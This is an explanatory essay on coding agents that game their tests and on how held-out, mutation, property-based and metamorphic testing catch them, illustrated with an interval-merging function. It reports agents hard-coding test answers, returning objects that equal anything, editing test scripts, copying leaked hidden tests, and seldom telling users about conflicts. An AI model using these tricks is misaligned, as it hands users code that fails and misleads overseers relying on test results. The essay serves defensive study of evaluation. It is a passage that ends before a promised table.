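# Mutation, metamorphic and property-based testing as checks on coding agents that game their tests

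## How code can pass its tests without doing the task

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, writes code and runs commands over many steps to complete a programming task. Developers commonly judge its work with a test suite, a set of short checks that each run the code on an input and examine the result. Researchers also use test suites to compare agents on benchmarks. SWE-bench, one of the best known, consists of real bug reports from open-source projects, and an agent scores a point when its fix makes the project's tests pass. Companies also train agents by rewarding them when their code passes the tests.

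Tests are easy to run, and there may be few other ways to check an agent's code. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) note in *SpecBench* that on long tasks agents produce more code than any developer can meaningfully review. But a program can pass all its tests and still not do what the user wanted. Mutation testing, property-based testing and metamorphic testing, which all predate coding agents, might expose such programs. How much they can help depends on how the programs manage to pass their tests.

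### Why a test suite is only a proxy

Most programs have to handle far more inputs than a test suite can try. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra gives the example of a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. Trying all 2^54 possible multiplications would take more than 10,000 years, even at some tens of microseconds each. A tester can't try only the multiplications that matter, because nobody knows in advance which few the machine will have to perform. Dijkstra concludes that testing can reveal bugs but can never prove that there are none.

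Testing can sometimes show that a program has no bugs, as Hillel Wayne points out in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*. If a function has few enough possible inputs, a tester can try them all. A tester can also divide the inputs into classes, prove that a program which is right on one member of a class is right on the rest, and then test one member of each. In everyday testing, people usually skip the proof and assume that the program handles similar inputs in a similar way, so one test on a pair of overlapping intervals stands in for every such pair. This assumption is reasonable when the code's author paid no attention to the particular test inputs. It is much less safe when the author is an agent that could read them, because the agent can write code that treats those inputs differently from all others. It therefore matters whether tests are visible or held out.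 An agent can read or run visible tests while it works. Held-out tests cover the same task, but somebody runs them afterwards and the agent never sees them.

More tests do not help if they check something other than what the user wanted. Alibaba's Qwen Team argues in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that any check a computer can run is only a proxy for what a person intends. In one of the paper's examples, a task that an automated pipeline extracted from GitHub, the user wanted a fix for a package that failed to load when an optional library was missing, but the tests checked unrelated plasma physics.

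A suite can also omit a whole side of the task, so code can pass without doing that part even when nobody cheats. Zhao and colleagues examined a C compiler that the model Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. It passed a standard suite of more than 900 C programs, which checks whether correct programs produce correct output but not whether the compiler rejects incorrect ones. The compiler accepted programs that declare the same variable twice, or that contain a command to leave a loop where there is no loop.

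Some requests concern more than behaviour. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) had two agents rebuild a data table for web pages as a reusable library. A library has no visible effect until an application calls it, so the 222 tests ran against a small demo application. In seven of the twelve runs where the agents had access to the tests, they wrote at least part of the tested behaviour directly into the demo and left the matching part of the library unused or missing. All seven runs passed 221 or 222 of the tests.

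### What a test oracle is

Every test needs a way to tell whether an output is right, which testers call a test oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to a 1978 paper by William Howden. An oracle can be a table, a hand-calculated value or a simulated result, among other forms, according to a later definition by Howden that the software-testing site DevelopSense quotes.

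Consider a function `merge(intervals)`. It takes a list of closed intervals with integer endpoints, where `[1,3]` means the stretch of the number line from 1 to 3, both ends included. It returns a sorted list of intervals that do not touch or overlap and that together cover the same stretch. Intervals that share an endpoint become one, so `[1,2]` and `[2,3]` turn into `[1,3]`. But `[1,2]` and `[3,4]` stay apart, because nothing covers the gap between 2 and 3. Suppose that the agent can see three tests:

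- `[[1,3],[2,6]]` gives `[[1,6]]`
- `[[1,2],[4,5]]` gives `[[1,2],[4,5]]`
- `[]` gives `[]`

The oracle here is a stored answer for each input, so it can't check a fourth input until somebody works out the right answer. A reference solution, which is a program already accepted as correct, such as the developers' own fix for a bug, can supply that answer. Another option is to check only part of what makes an answer right. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) illustrates this with a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. An assertion might require that any year the function reports as a leap year be divisible by 4. This works for every year without a table of answers, but it also passes a function that reports 1900 as a leap year, because 1900 is divisible by 4 and the assertion doesn't check the exception for centuries.

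Barr and colleagues compare an oracle with a hypothetical "ground truth" that always gives the right verdict. They call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. In general, no oracle can be both. The leap-year assertion is complete but not sound. Another of the Qwen Team's examples has the opposite fault. The instruction was "Code to delete a dataset", but the test required a message containing a typo, so a correct program fails unless it happens to repeat the typo. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) cites an audit in which OpenAI examined 138 benchmark tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve. In at least 59.4% of them, the tests rejected correct solutions. Any extra check on agents' code should therefore be judged by the correct programs it rejects as well as the incorrect ones it catches.

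Mughal and Bilal observe that an oracle derived from existing code accepts whatever that code does now. It can catch a later change, but not a bug that is already there. An agent that writes its tests by running its own program and recording the output has this kind of oracle.

### Forms of test gaming

Test gaming means making the tests pass without doing the task they are meant to check. When it happens in training, researchers call it reward hacking. It differs from honest failure, though the two are sometimes hard to tell apart. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) uses a language model to label agents' edits. Its instructions define a hack as an edit meant to pass the tests by some means other than a correct general implementation. An ordinary attempt is not a hack, even if it is wrong or incomplete.

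Overfitted code passes the visible tests but fails on other valid inputs, whether deliberately or by mistake. The term is useful because it's hard to infer intent from finished code. The effect can be large. When coding agents in *AgentSWE* (2026) had to improve other agents, their work raised scores by 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on the held-out ones.

The crudest method is to store the answers. One *SpecBench* task called for a C compiler. OpenAI's agent Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and put the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" computes a short fingerprint of each program it receives, looks that up in the table and emits code that prints the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Codex had earlier written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and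 43% of the held-out ones. But the agent was working inside a search procedure that kept whichever version scored highest on the visible tests, so the procedure kept the table instead of the genuine compiler.

A program that otherwise does the task can also contain stored answers. *ImpossibleBench*, a benchmark that alters tests so that they contradict the task, gives the example of a function for recognising prime numbers and a test that requires it to classify 7 as not prime. A single line that returns "false" when the input is 7 lets the function pass. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, looks for such lines by comparing the constants in new code with those in the tests. It then changes a suspicious input slightly to check whether the program still works.

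Heuristics are harder to classify. An agent may write a rule that gives right answers on the tested inputs and many others without solving the problem in general. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, describe programs that try every possibility for small inputs and return a fixed value for large ones, such as 0 when 0 is nearly always correct. They count this as misaligned behaviour but not as reward hacking, since it may be the agent's best effort at a problem it cannot solve. *TestJack* describes a case that is harder to excuse. If the tests expect a particular error message for bad data, an agent can wrap its whole program in a handler that turns any failure into that message. The tests then pass, but the program misreports every unrelated fault.

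A program's features can also each work alone but fail together. Agents in *SpecBench* had to write a SQL database. The visible tests covered SQL features one at a time, such as joining two tables or grouping rows, and agents often wrote separate code for each feature, which passed. But when a query joined employees to departments and then grouped the result by a column that came from the join, the grouping code could not find the column. One such database passed all of the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues found this the most common kind of failure and do not regard it as deliberate. One would expect it from an agent that writes code to pass one test at a time.

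Finally, an agent can interfere with the tests. It can delete a failing test, weaken a comparison or change the settings that determine which tests run. *ImpossibleBench* records a variant that leaves the test files alone. The function returns an object whose equality operator always returns true, so the comparison succeeds whatever value the test expects.

Running more tests can only catch problems that show up in a program's outputs. Stored answers usually show up as soon as a tester tries inputs outside the table. Features that do not work together show up when an input combines them. A heuristic shows up only on inputs where its rule breaks down, and these may be so few that a tester needs luck or skill to find one. The object that equals everything would pass any number of further tests of the same kind, but would probably fail a check of its contents.

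An agent can tamper with the test files without any sign of it in how its program behaves. If the program is wrong, running the original tests will reveal the fault. But Gabor and colleagues saw Google's Gemini modify the testing script before its last run although its program was correct, even by the original script. No test input could have revealed that change. The same is true when an agent finds the developers' own fix online and copies it. Somebody has to check what the agent did, as well as what its code does, to catch these cases.

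### Three programs that pass

The three visible tests for `merge` are easy to satisfy. Here are three programs in Python that do so.

```python
def H(intervals):
    merged = []
    for start, end in sorted(intervals):
        last_end = merged[-1][1] if merged else None
        if merged and start <= last_end:
            merged[-1][1] = max(last_end, end)
        else:
            merged.append([start, end])
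    return merged

def G(intervals):
    answers = {"[[1, 3], [2, 6]]": [[1, 6]],
               "[[1, 2], [4, 5]]": [[1, 2], [4, 5]],
               "[]": []}
    return answers.get(str(intervals), intervals)

def S(intervals):
    merged = []
    for start, end in intervals:
        last_end = merged[-1][1] if merged else None
        if merged and start <= last_end:
            merged[-1][1] = end
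        else:
            merged.append([start, end])
    return merged
```

Program H is correct. It sorts the intervals by start and goes through them in order, tracking where the most recent merged interval ends (`last_end`). If the next interval starts at or before that point, H joins the two and keeps the larger end. Otherwise it begins a new merged interval.

Program G stores the answers for the three test inputs and returns any other input unchanged. It needs only the first stored answer, because the correct output for the other two tests is the input itself, so a program that returned every input unchanged would pass those two.

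Program S is H with two details missing. It does not sort, and when it joins two intervals it takes the end of the newer one without checking which end is further right. Neither omission affects the visible tests, where the intervals happen to arrive in order and no interval lies inside another. On other inputs the programs part ways:

| Input | Correct answer (and H) | G | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| `[[1,3],[2,7]]` | `[[1,7]]` | `[[1,3],[2,7]]` | `[[1,7]]` |
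| `[[1,10],[2,3]]` | `[[1,10]]` | `[[1,10],[2,3]]` | `[[1,3]]` |
| `[[4,5],[1,2]]` | `[[1,2],[4,5]]` | `[[4,5],[1,2]]` | `[[4,2]]` |
| `[[1,2],[7,9]]` | `[[1,2],[7,9]]` | `[[1,2],[7,9]]` | `[[1,2],[7,9]]` |

Both G and S are overfitted. G is plainly a case of test gaming, but it is impossible to tell whether S is. The agent may have noticed that the tests never require sorting, or it may have made a mistake that people also make. S also gives the right answer whenever the intervals arrive in order of their starts and none ends before an earlier one does, so the fault could go unnoticed for a long time in an application whose data usually looks like that.

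Mutation testing checks the test suite. It makes small changes to a program such as H, for instance by removing the sort, and counts how many of the altered copies fail at least one test. Property-based and metamorphic testing check the program itself. Property-based testing generates many inputs and checks that a general statement holds for each, such as that the output intervals are in order and do not overlap. Metamorphic testing changes an input in a stated way, for instance by shuffling the list, and checks that the output changes, or stays the same, as it should.

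## What held-out tests reveal and what they miss

The simplest defence against test gaming is to hold out some tests. This easily catches program G, whose stored answers cover only the visible tests, but it catches program S only if a held-out test contains intervals that are out of order or nested. Mutation testing, property-based testing and metamorphic testing all take more work than holding out tests, so they are worth using only if they catch programs that held-out tests miss.

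### Lessons from automated program repair

The problem is older than language models. In the early 2010s researchers built tools that repair bugs by trial and error. One of the best known, GenProg, deletes pieces of a faulty program or copies code from one part of it to another. It favours the variants that pass more tests and stops when one passes them all. Its developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 defects in C programs.

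Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, examined the patches and found that GenProg had correctly fixed two of the 55 defects. For 37 of the defects, the patches gave wrong output even on the test suite's own inputs. Some tests checked only for exit code 0, the usual signal for "no error", and not what the program printed. Of the 110 patches that did produce correct output on those inputs, 104 only removed functionality. Some patches also opened security holes. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. It found patches that passed the tests for 27 defects, compared with 18 for GenProg. Gabor and colleagues retell a simpler case, in which GenProg had to sort a list and returned an empty one, because the test required only that the output be in order.

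When Qi and colleagues added tests that exposed these patches as wrong and ran GenProg again, it found no patches at all. One likely reason is that GenProg could generate few correct repairs. Present-day agents can write a much wider range of programs, so a stricter test suite is more likely to lead them to a correct one.

In the same year, Smith, Barr and colleagues ran an experiment much like the later ones on coding agents, in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* They took 998 faulty programs that students had written for six short C assignments in an introductory course. Each assignment had two test suites. The instructor wrote one from the assignment's text, and a tool called KLEE generated most of the other from a correct solution, so that the tests exercised every branch of that solution. Smith and colleagues had GenProg and a similar tool repair the programs using the instructor's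 tests, then ran the generated tests on the patches that passed. The median patch passed only 75% of the generated tests. If a program had already passed most of its tests before the repair, the repair was more likely to break something than to fix it. Le, Thung and colleagues found that overfitting also occurs in tools that derive patches by analysing the program's meaning.

Language models have not removed the problem. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025), 229 bug fixes by Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed tests that a separate tool had generated for the same bugs. Of these, 50 (21.8%) failed the developers' tests, and with GPT-4o the share was 33%. The fault can lie with the fix or the generated test, since a wrong fix passes only if the test is too weak to catch it. Agents that write their own test to reproduce a bug run the same risk. *Understanding Automated Program Repair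 Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025) compared two such agents. One chose its own steps, and on 17–26% of tasks its fixes passed its own test but failed the developers' tests. The other followed a fixed sequence of steps, and this happened on 4–5% of tasks.

### The gap on long tasks

Zhao and colleagues designed *SpecBench* around held-out tests. Each of its 30 tasks calls for a complete system, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agent receives a written specification and a visible suite, with 59 tests on average, each covering one feature. The held-out suite, with 93 tests on average, combines those features as a user would. Every task comes with a reference solution that passes both suites, which shows that the tests are possible to satisfy. The measure is a subtraction:

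gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, so the visible scores hardly separated good programs from bad ones. The held-out scores varied widely. Less capable models had larger gaps between the two scores, but even the strongest had some gap. Anthropic's agent Claude Code had an average gap of between 43 and 48 points with each of three search procedures. Giving the agents more steps did not reliably close the gap, and sometimes widened it.

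The gap also grew with task size, which Zhao and colleagues measured by lines of code in the reference solution. The 90th percentile of the gap, which only one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 or 28 points (the paper gives both figures) for every tenfold increase in size. The fit is loose, with size accounting for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). But the worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000.

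One of the widest gaps, 97 points, came from the "compiler" that looked up its outputs in a 2,900-line table. Held-out tests work best against programs like this. But Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. Far more often, features that worked alone failed when combined, or the agent had missed edge cases.

One remedy for agents that fail on combinations of features is to show them tests of combinations. Zhao and colleagues tried this, and in one version made the visible tests about as demanding as the held-out ones. On the SQL database, the gap between visible and held-out scores fell from 35 points to 9, although that task has only 11 held-out tests, so each is worth about nine points. On the C compiler the gap rose by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed. Zhao and colleagues conclude that richer tests help when an agent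 can already do the work and lacks only the feedback. Richer tests did not help GenProg, which lacked the ability to do the work.

### Contest problems and model judges

*EvilGenie* uses held-out tests on much shorter programs. Gabor and colleagues took 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. For each problem, they held out a random 30% of the tests, up to ten, and left the rest in the agent's folder with the script that runs them. The agent could read, edit or delete these files and did not know that other tests existed. The researchers ran OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI, and manually reviewed the programs that their automatic checks flagged.

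On nine of the problems, the tests rejected valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. Agents stored answers far more often on these problems. Codex, for example, did so on four of the nine and on one of the other 145.

Across all three agents, 14 programs passed every visible test and failed at least one held-out test. The reviewers' labels show why:

| What the program did | Sound problems (145) | Problems with faulty tests (9) |
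|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt, but too slow or missing an edge case | 4 | 0 |
| Used a heuristic | 3 | 0 |
| Stored answers | 2 | 5 |

On the sound problems, four programs were honest and two had stored answers. Each honest program failed one held-out test, three because they were too slow and one because it overlooked an edge case. The held-out tests correctly rejected these programs, but anyone who read every held-out failure as cheating would have accused four honest attempts out of nine.

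Held-out tests also miss some bad programs. Claude Code wrote heuristics for 30 of the sound problems, and only six passed the visible tests. The held-out tests caught three of those six and missed the other three, because LiveCodeBench's tests included too few inputs on which the heuristic fails. No program with stored answers passed both the visible and held-out tests on a sound problem. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because only two such programs passed the visible tests.

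Gabor and colleagues compared held-out tests with model judges, which are language models that read the problem and the finished program and classify the program as a legitimate attempt, a heuristic or a case of reward hacking. On the sound problems, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no errors. GPT-5 made one, misclassifying a legitimate program with an adjustable parameter as a heuristic. Gabor and colleagues concluded that judges work very well and that held-out tests add little, and they dropped the tests from their later runs.

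That conclusion rests on only 12 true cases of reward hacking among the 308 programs used to compare the judges, including those on problems with faulty tests. GPT-5 missed two of the 12, which gives a 95% confidence interval for its miss rate of about 2% to 48%. Both misses involved a problem with a faulty test. GPT-5 was not given the tests, so the hacks could look like honest mistakes. The reviewers also checked only a sample of the programs that nothing had flagged, so there may be other hacks that every method missed.

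Short contest programs are probably easy for a model to judge, too. In *ImpossibleBench*, model monitors detected 86–89% of cheating on contest problems but only 42–65% on SWE-bench tasks, where the code spans many files. A model judge can usefully supplement tests, especially for catching stored answers, which are easy to see in the code. There is much less evidence that a judge could replace tests on a large project.

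### Tests that no honest program should pass

*ImpossibleBench*, the benchmark whose tests contradict the task, measures gaming without relying on a gap between visible and held-out test results. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini had a language model alter the tests of existing benchmarks. A "one-off" version changes one expected answer. For `merge`, it might require `[[1,3],[2,6]]` to give `[[1,5]]` instead of `[[1,6]]`. A "conflicting" version keeps the right test and adds a wrong one. The instructions tell the agent to follow the specification, to leave the tests alone, and to stop and explain if a test is flawed. Since a correct program must fail, the share of tasks that an agent passes is its cheating rate.

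GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off contest problems. Stricter instructions reduced its cheating on the conflicting contest problems from 92% to 1%. An option to stop and call for a human reduced its cheating on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%.

Newer models can still cheat at high rates. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) ran impossible coding tasks in September and October 2026, and GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of them. Three models together accounted for 264 episodes of cheating, and the agent clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 27% of these. A bare report that all tests pass would be true, so the user might have no reason to look further.

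A pass on an impossible task is strong but not conclusive evidence of gaming. In one of the benchmark's examples, the original test requires an error message to contain one name and the added test requires it to contain another, so a message that mentions both would satisfy both tests without any trick. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, the pass rate dropped almost to zero. An earlier version of *ImpossibleBench* notes that most of the remaining passes seemed to come from programs general enough to accommodate the unexpected tests.

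Some of the altered tests were broken. Zhong and colleagues kept an altered SWE-bench test only if it failed on both the developers' fix and the unfixed code. A test file that doesn't run fails on everything, so this check does not remove it. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) later used the benchmark and discarded 54 of the 348 one-off SWE-bench tasks and 66 of the 348 conflicting ones, because the changed files would not compile or had similar faults.

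Gabor and colleagues object that in many of the counted cheats, the agent corrects a wrong test, which breaks the instructions but is arguably what a user would want. They add that gaming on solvable tasks, which *EvilGenie* measures, is arguably more worrying.

*ImpossibleBench* estimates how readily a model games tests in general. A developer can't use it to determine whether a particular program, written by an agent for a solvable task, games its tests. A more practical lesson from the paper is that developers can hide all the tests from the agent, but when the tests were hidden, agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks.

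### Whether a gap shows gaming

Zhao and colleagues count any positive gap as reward hacking. They reason that the held-out tests require nothing beyond the specification and that the reference solution passes both suites, so a program that follows the specification would pass both too. They conclude that a program that passes only the visible suite must have done so without following the specification.

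*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) rejects this inference, because ordinary mistakes can produce the same result. In its main experiment, a model must combine a few given numbers into an expression that equals a target, but it can also edit the test or the target. The researchers can check the arithmetic exactly, so they know for certain when a model has passed the test without solving the puzzle. They did not have this certainty when they gave the trained models ordinary coding problems with up to three visible tests each. For those problems, a model judge read every program that passed the visible tests and counted it as reward hacking only if it copied values from those tests or returned a fixed answer designed to pass them. The judge's agreement with human reviewers ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement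 is perfect.

Two of their examples show that programs with a gap can differ in ways that test results alone don't reveal. One adds up how long a poison acts when each dose lasts a fixed time. It goes wrong when one dose begins before the previous one has worn off, and none of the visible tests has overlapping doses. Khalifa and colleagues class this as an honest bug, and it is much like program S. The other program should find the largest divisor of a number that is smaller than the number itself. The visible tests use 3 and 7, for which the answer is 1, so the program always returns 1, with a comment that it overrides the implementation to make the test pass.

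The study by Smith and colleagues provides further evidence that a gap can arise without gaming. Students saw only how many of the instructor's tests their programs had passed, not the tests themselves, so they could not have stored the answers. Their programs still overfitted, and the repair tools did not overfit significantly less than the students' programs.

Agents can score lower on held-out tests than on visible ones without cheating. Suppose that each feature of a program works in 90% of the cases that tests try, and that faults in different features are independent. Tests of one feature then pass 90% of the time. Tests that need three features to work at once pass 0.9³ of the time, or about 73%, which is 17 points lower. *SpecBench*'s visible tests check features individually and its held-out tests combine them, though its agents usually passed more than 90% of the visible tests.

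Zhao and colleagues' results include a similar case. They ran their tests on the C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision, and it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. They present this 14.5-point gap as evidence that reward hacking extends to development under human guidance. But the compiler's developers had never used *SpecBench*'s visible tests, so it can't have gamed them. Almost all of the gap came from the compiler's failure to reject invalid programs, which its own test suite never included, and nothing suggests that the model was avoiding the work.

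The definition is even broader in an earlier study that Zhao and colleagues reprint with the paper. Agents had to speed up small pieces of code for graphics processors. The researchers counted an attempt as reward hacking if the code ran faster alone but did not speed up the training of a whole model, and 73.8% of attempts fit that description. But a real speedup can make no visible difference to a training run that spends little time on that piece of code.

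Part of the disagreement is about what "reward hacking" means. If it means any test score that overstates how well a program works, every gap qualifies. If it means getting around the task, a gap is only a reason to read the code, and Zhao and colleagues themselves say that the most common failure in *SpecBench* is not deliberate. A user deciding whether to accept a program can mostly ignore the distinction, since S and G are both wrong. It matters to anyone who reports how often a model cheats or chooses a remedy, because a model that overlooks edge cases needs different training from one that copies answers out of the test file.

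A small gap doesn't guarantee that a program works either. A program that fails every test has a gap of zero, and Zhao and colleagues recorded gaps of zero for C compilers that did not work. The held-out pass rate is usually more informative.

### Why tests from one source share blind spots

Suppose a developer writes 20 tests for `merge`. In every test, the intervals are listed in order and none lies inside another. The developer holds out six tests at random and shows the agent the other 14. Program S passes all 20, so it would pass the held-out tests whichever six the developer picked. It would also pass a hundred more tests written the same way.

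More generally, let *p* be the share of tests from a given source that would expose a certain fault. If someone draws *k* held-out tests independently from that source, the chance that all of them miss the fault is (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 5% and ten held-out tests, they all miss it about 60% of the time. If *p* is zero, as it is for S, they always miss it. Held-out tests are less likely to expose the remaining faults when the visible tests come from the same source, because the agent has usually fixed whatever the visible tests exposed. The faults that remain tend to be those that the source seldom or never exposes.

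Held-out tests can repeat the visible ones. *Dr. Boot* (2025) examined a training set of 1,951 programming problems and found 89 whose hidden tests were identical to the examples in the problem statement. In many others, the hidden tests differed from the examples only in form. Code that hard-codes the example answers would pass such tests, so training on them would reward a model for hard-coding.

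Tests from a different source can help. *SpecBench* benefits from this because its held-out tests combine features that the visible tests check one at a time. Smith and colleagues found that the source made a large difference. They first had the tools repair programs against the instructor's tests and checked the patches on tests generated by KLEE. When they swapped the two suites, the patches did much worse on the held-out tests. The instructor had based the tests on what the program was supposed to do, while KLEE had generated its tests from the code of one solution.

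Tests written by a separate model can still contain the same mistake as the code. In *ExecCritic* (2026), one model writes tests for a bug without seeing the fix, and a second model writes the fix and cannot change the tests. This raised the share of SWE-bench tasks solved, but the paper warns that both models can misread the bug report in the same way. If both treat `[1,2]` and `[3,4]` as intervals that should merge because 2 and 3 are consecutive, the incorrect fix will pass the test.

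Held-out tests also have to stay hidden. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, describes an agent that found a web page with a benchmark's hidden tests and the official fix. Another agent obtained the hidden test files and copied the expected error message into its code. This would show up in a record of the agents' actions but not in the test results. Even without a leak, a test no longer counts as unseen once it has guided a repair, as *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out. A developer who reports each held-out failure to the agent and asks for another attempt gradually turns held-out tests into visible ones.

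Writing tests from an independent source takes effort, and on SWE-bench even the developers' own tests have accepted wrong fixes, so researchers have had to strengthen them. It would help to know where a suite is weak before relying on it, but pass rates don't show that. The developer with 20 orderly tests sees 20 passes each for H and S, and can't tell from them that sorting went untested.

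## How mutation testing works and what its score measures

A developer can find out whether the 20 orderly tests check sorting by removing the sort from program H and running them again. All 20 still pass. Mutation testing repeats this experiment with many small changes.

### The procedure

Mutation testing starts with a program that passes its whole test suite. A tool applies mutation operators to the program, which are rules for making small changes. *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) describes the five operators that Google's tool uses. They replace an arithmetic operator (`+` with `-`), a logical connective ("and" with "or") or a comparison (`>` with `<`), insert an operator that negates or increments a value, or delete a statement. Each change produces a mutant, a copy of the program that differs from the original in one place.

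The tool then runs the suite on every mutant. If at least one test fails, the suite has killed the mutant. If every test passes, the mutant survives, which means the tests cannot detect that change.

Surviving mutants can reveal gaps that code coverage does not. Coverage measures the share of the code that the tests execute. In *Testing your Tests*, Paquatte and Goldstein (2020) mutated bidict, an open-source Python library whose tests had 100% coverage. They replaced the function that deletes an entry with one that deletes nothing and only raises the usual error if the entry does not exist. All the tests still passed, because they executed the deletion code without checking that the entry was gone.

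The result of the whole procedure is a fraction:

mutation score = mutants killed / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

An equivalent mutant behaves exactly like the original program, so no correct test can kill it.

### Scoring the tests for `merge`

Here are five mutants of H, first with the three visible tests and then with three more:

| Change to H | Three visible tests | After adding three tests |
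|---|---|---|
| `<=` becomes `<` | survives | killed by `[[1,2],[2,3]]` |
| `max(last_end, end)` becomes `end` | survives | killed by `[[1,10],[2,3]]` |
| `sorted(intervals)` becomes `intervals` | survives | killed by `[[4,5],[1,2]]` |
| `<=` becomes `>=` | killed | killed |
| `return merged` becomes `return []` | killed | killed |

None of the five mutants is equivalent to H, so the visible tests score 2/5. Each surviving mutant suggests a test to add. Changing `<=` to `<` only matters when one interval starts where another ends, and no visible test has such a pair. Replacing the maximum only matters when one interval lies inside another, and removing the sort only matters when the list is out of order.

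The developer writes a test for each case and works out the correct answers, `[[1,3]]`, `[[1,10]]` and `[[1,2],[4,5]]`, from the task description. The score rises to 5/5. The new tests also expose both overfitted programs. G fails all three, and S passes only the one with the shared endpoint. The developer could have written these tests without knowing that either program existed.

A score of 5/5 means only that the suite kills these five mutants. H gets the end of the most recent merged interval from `merged[-1][1]`. A sixth mutant could use `merged[0][1]`, the end of the first merged interval, and return the wrong result for `[[1,2],[4,6],[5,8]]`. It would survive all six tests because none of them has more than two intervals, so the score would drop to 5/6 with the same tests.

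The example also depends on having H. Benchmarks usually include a reference solution that a tester can mutate, but a user who asks an agent for new code usually has only the agent's program.

### Equivalent mutants

H sets `last_end` to `None` when there are no merged intervals yet. A tool might change `None` to `0`, which makes no difference because H checks whether `merged` is empty before it uses `last_end`. A tool that counted this mutant as an ordinary survivor would never report a perfect score, however good the tests were.

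No tool can recognise every equivalent mutant. Suppose a program carries out a calculation and then prints 1, and a mutant prints 2 instead. The two behave alike only if the calculation never finishes. A tool that could always identify equivalent mutants could therefore determine whether any given calculation finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do that. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980), in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, show that the same limit applies to generating tests. If a method could always produce tests that kill every non-equivalent mutant, we could tell whether a mutant is equivalent by running those tests on it and the original and comparing the results.

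Estimates of how many mutants are equivalent vary widely. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (Kiele, Saad and colleagues, 2026) cites a range of 5–20%. *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports only 2.0% for Major, a rule-based tool for Java. In *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025) examined 381 mutants written by a language model and judged 36% of them equivalent. In most of the equivalent ones, the model had only added a comment, sometimes one describing a bug that the code did not contain.

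The share of equivalent mutants matters when comparing scores. If a suite kills 80 of 100 mutants, its score is 80% if none of the survivors is equivalent and 94% if 15 of them are. Some published scores include equivalent mutants, such as those in *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), which argues that there are usually very few. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) points out that the default score of Stryker, a common mutation-testing tool, also includes them, whereas comparable studies of software that controls physical equipment remove 17–22% of all mutants as equivalent.

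People are not very reliable at identifying equivalent mutants by hand. *Cerebro* (2021) cites early research in which people misjudged about 20% of mutants. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Manually Created Equivalent Mutants* (2024), players of a testing game accepted some of their opponents' mutants as equivalent, but about 65% of those were not equivalent.

Language models can help detect equivalent mutants. Meta's detector initially found 47% of them, and 79% of the mutants it flagged were equivalent. After the researchers removed added comments and discarded mutants identical to the original, the combined process found 96%, and 95% of those it flagged were equivalent. Foster and colleagues attribute this mainly to most of the mutants being obvious. Models trained to detect equivalent mutants also do well on rule-based ones. In *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant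 Detection* (2026), they correctly classified more than 90% of mutants for each of the three most common operators in Java, while models that received only a prompt did worse.

### Mutants from rules and from language models

Rule-based operators change code without regard to what the program is for, whereas a language model can make a change that resembles a programmer's mistake. In the 2026 study by Wang and colleagues, for example, a model altered charting code so that it counted the columns of a dataset instead of its rows. A rule that swaps operators or deletes statements would not produce that mutant.

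In their 2024 study, Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches on 851 real bugs in Java programs. They counted a bug as detected if the tests that expose it also kill mutants of the corrected code. These are the results for Major and for GPT-4o with the study's own prompt:

| | Major | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Real bugs detected | 66.9% | 89.9% |
| Mutants that compile | 97.6% | 76.4% |
| Duplicate mutants | 0% | 7.8% |
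| Equivalent mutants | 2.0% | 3.1% |
| Time to generate each mutant | 0.08 s | 1.31 s |

GPT-4o detected more bugs than Major, but more of its mutants were useless. It also produced about 50% more mutants, which gave it more chances to detect bugs. But another rule-based tool, PIT, produced more than 340,000 mutants and detected only 40.1% of the bugs, so the number of mutants alone does not explain the difference. The language models in this comparison date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones probably write fewer mutants that fail to compile.

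A model can aim its mutants more precisely if it also sees the tests. Kiele and colleagues gave five models a problem, a correct solution and its tests, and asked for a subtle bug that would pass those tests. They used two collections of short Python problems, HumanEval and MBPP, for which other researchers had written much larger test suites. A mutant counted as a success if it passed the original tests and failed the larger suite:

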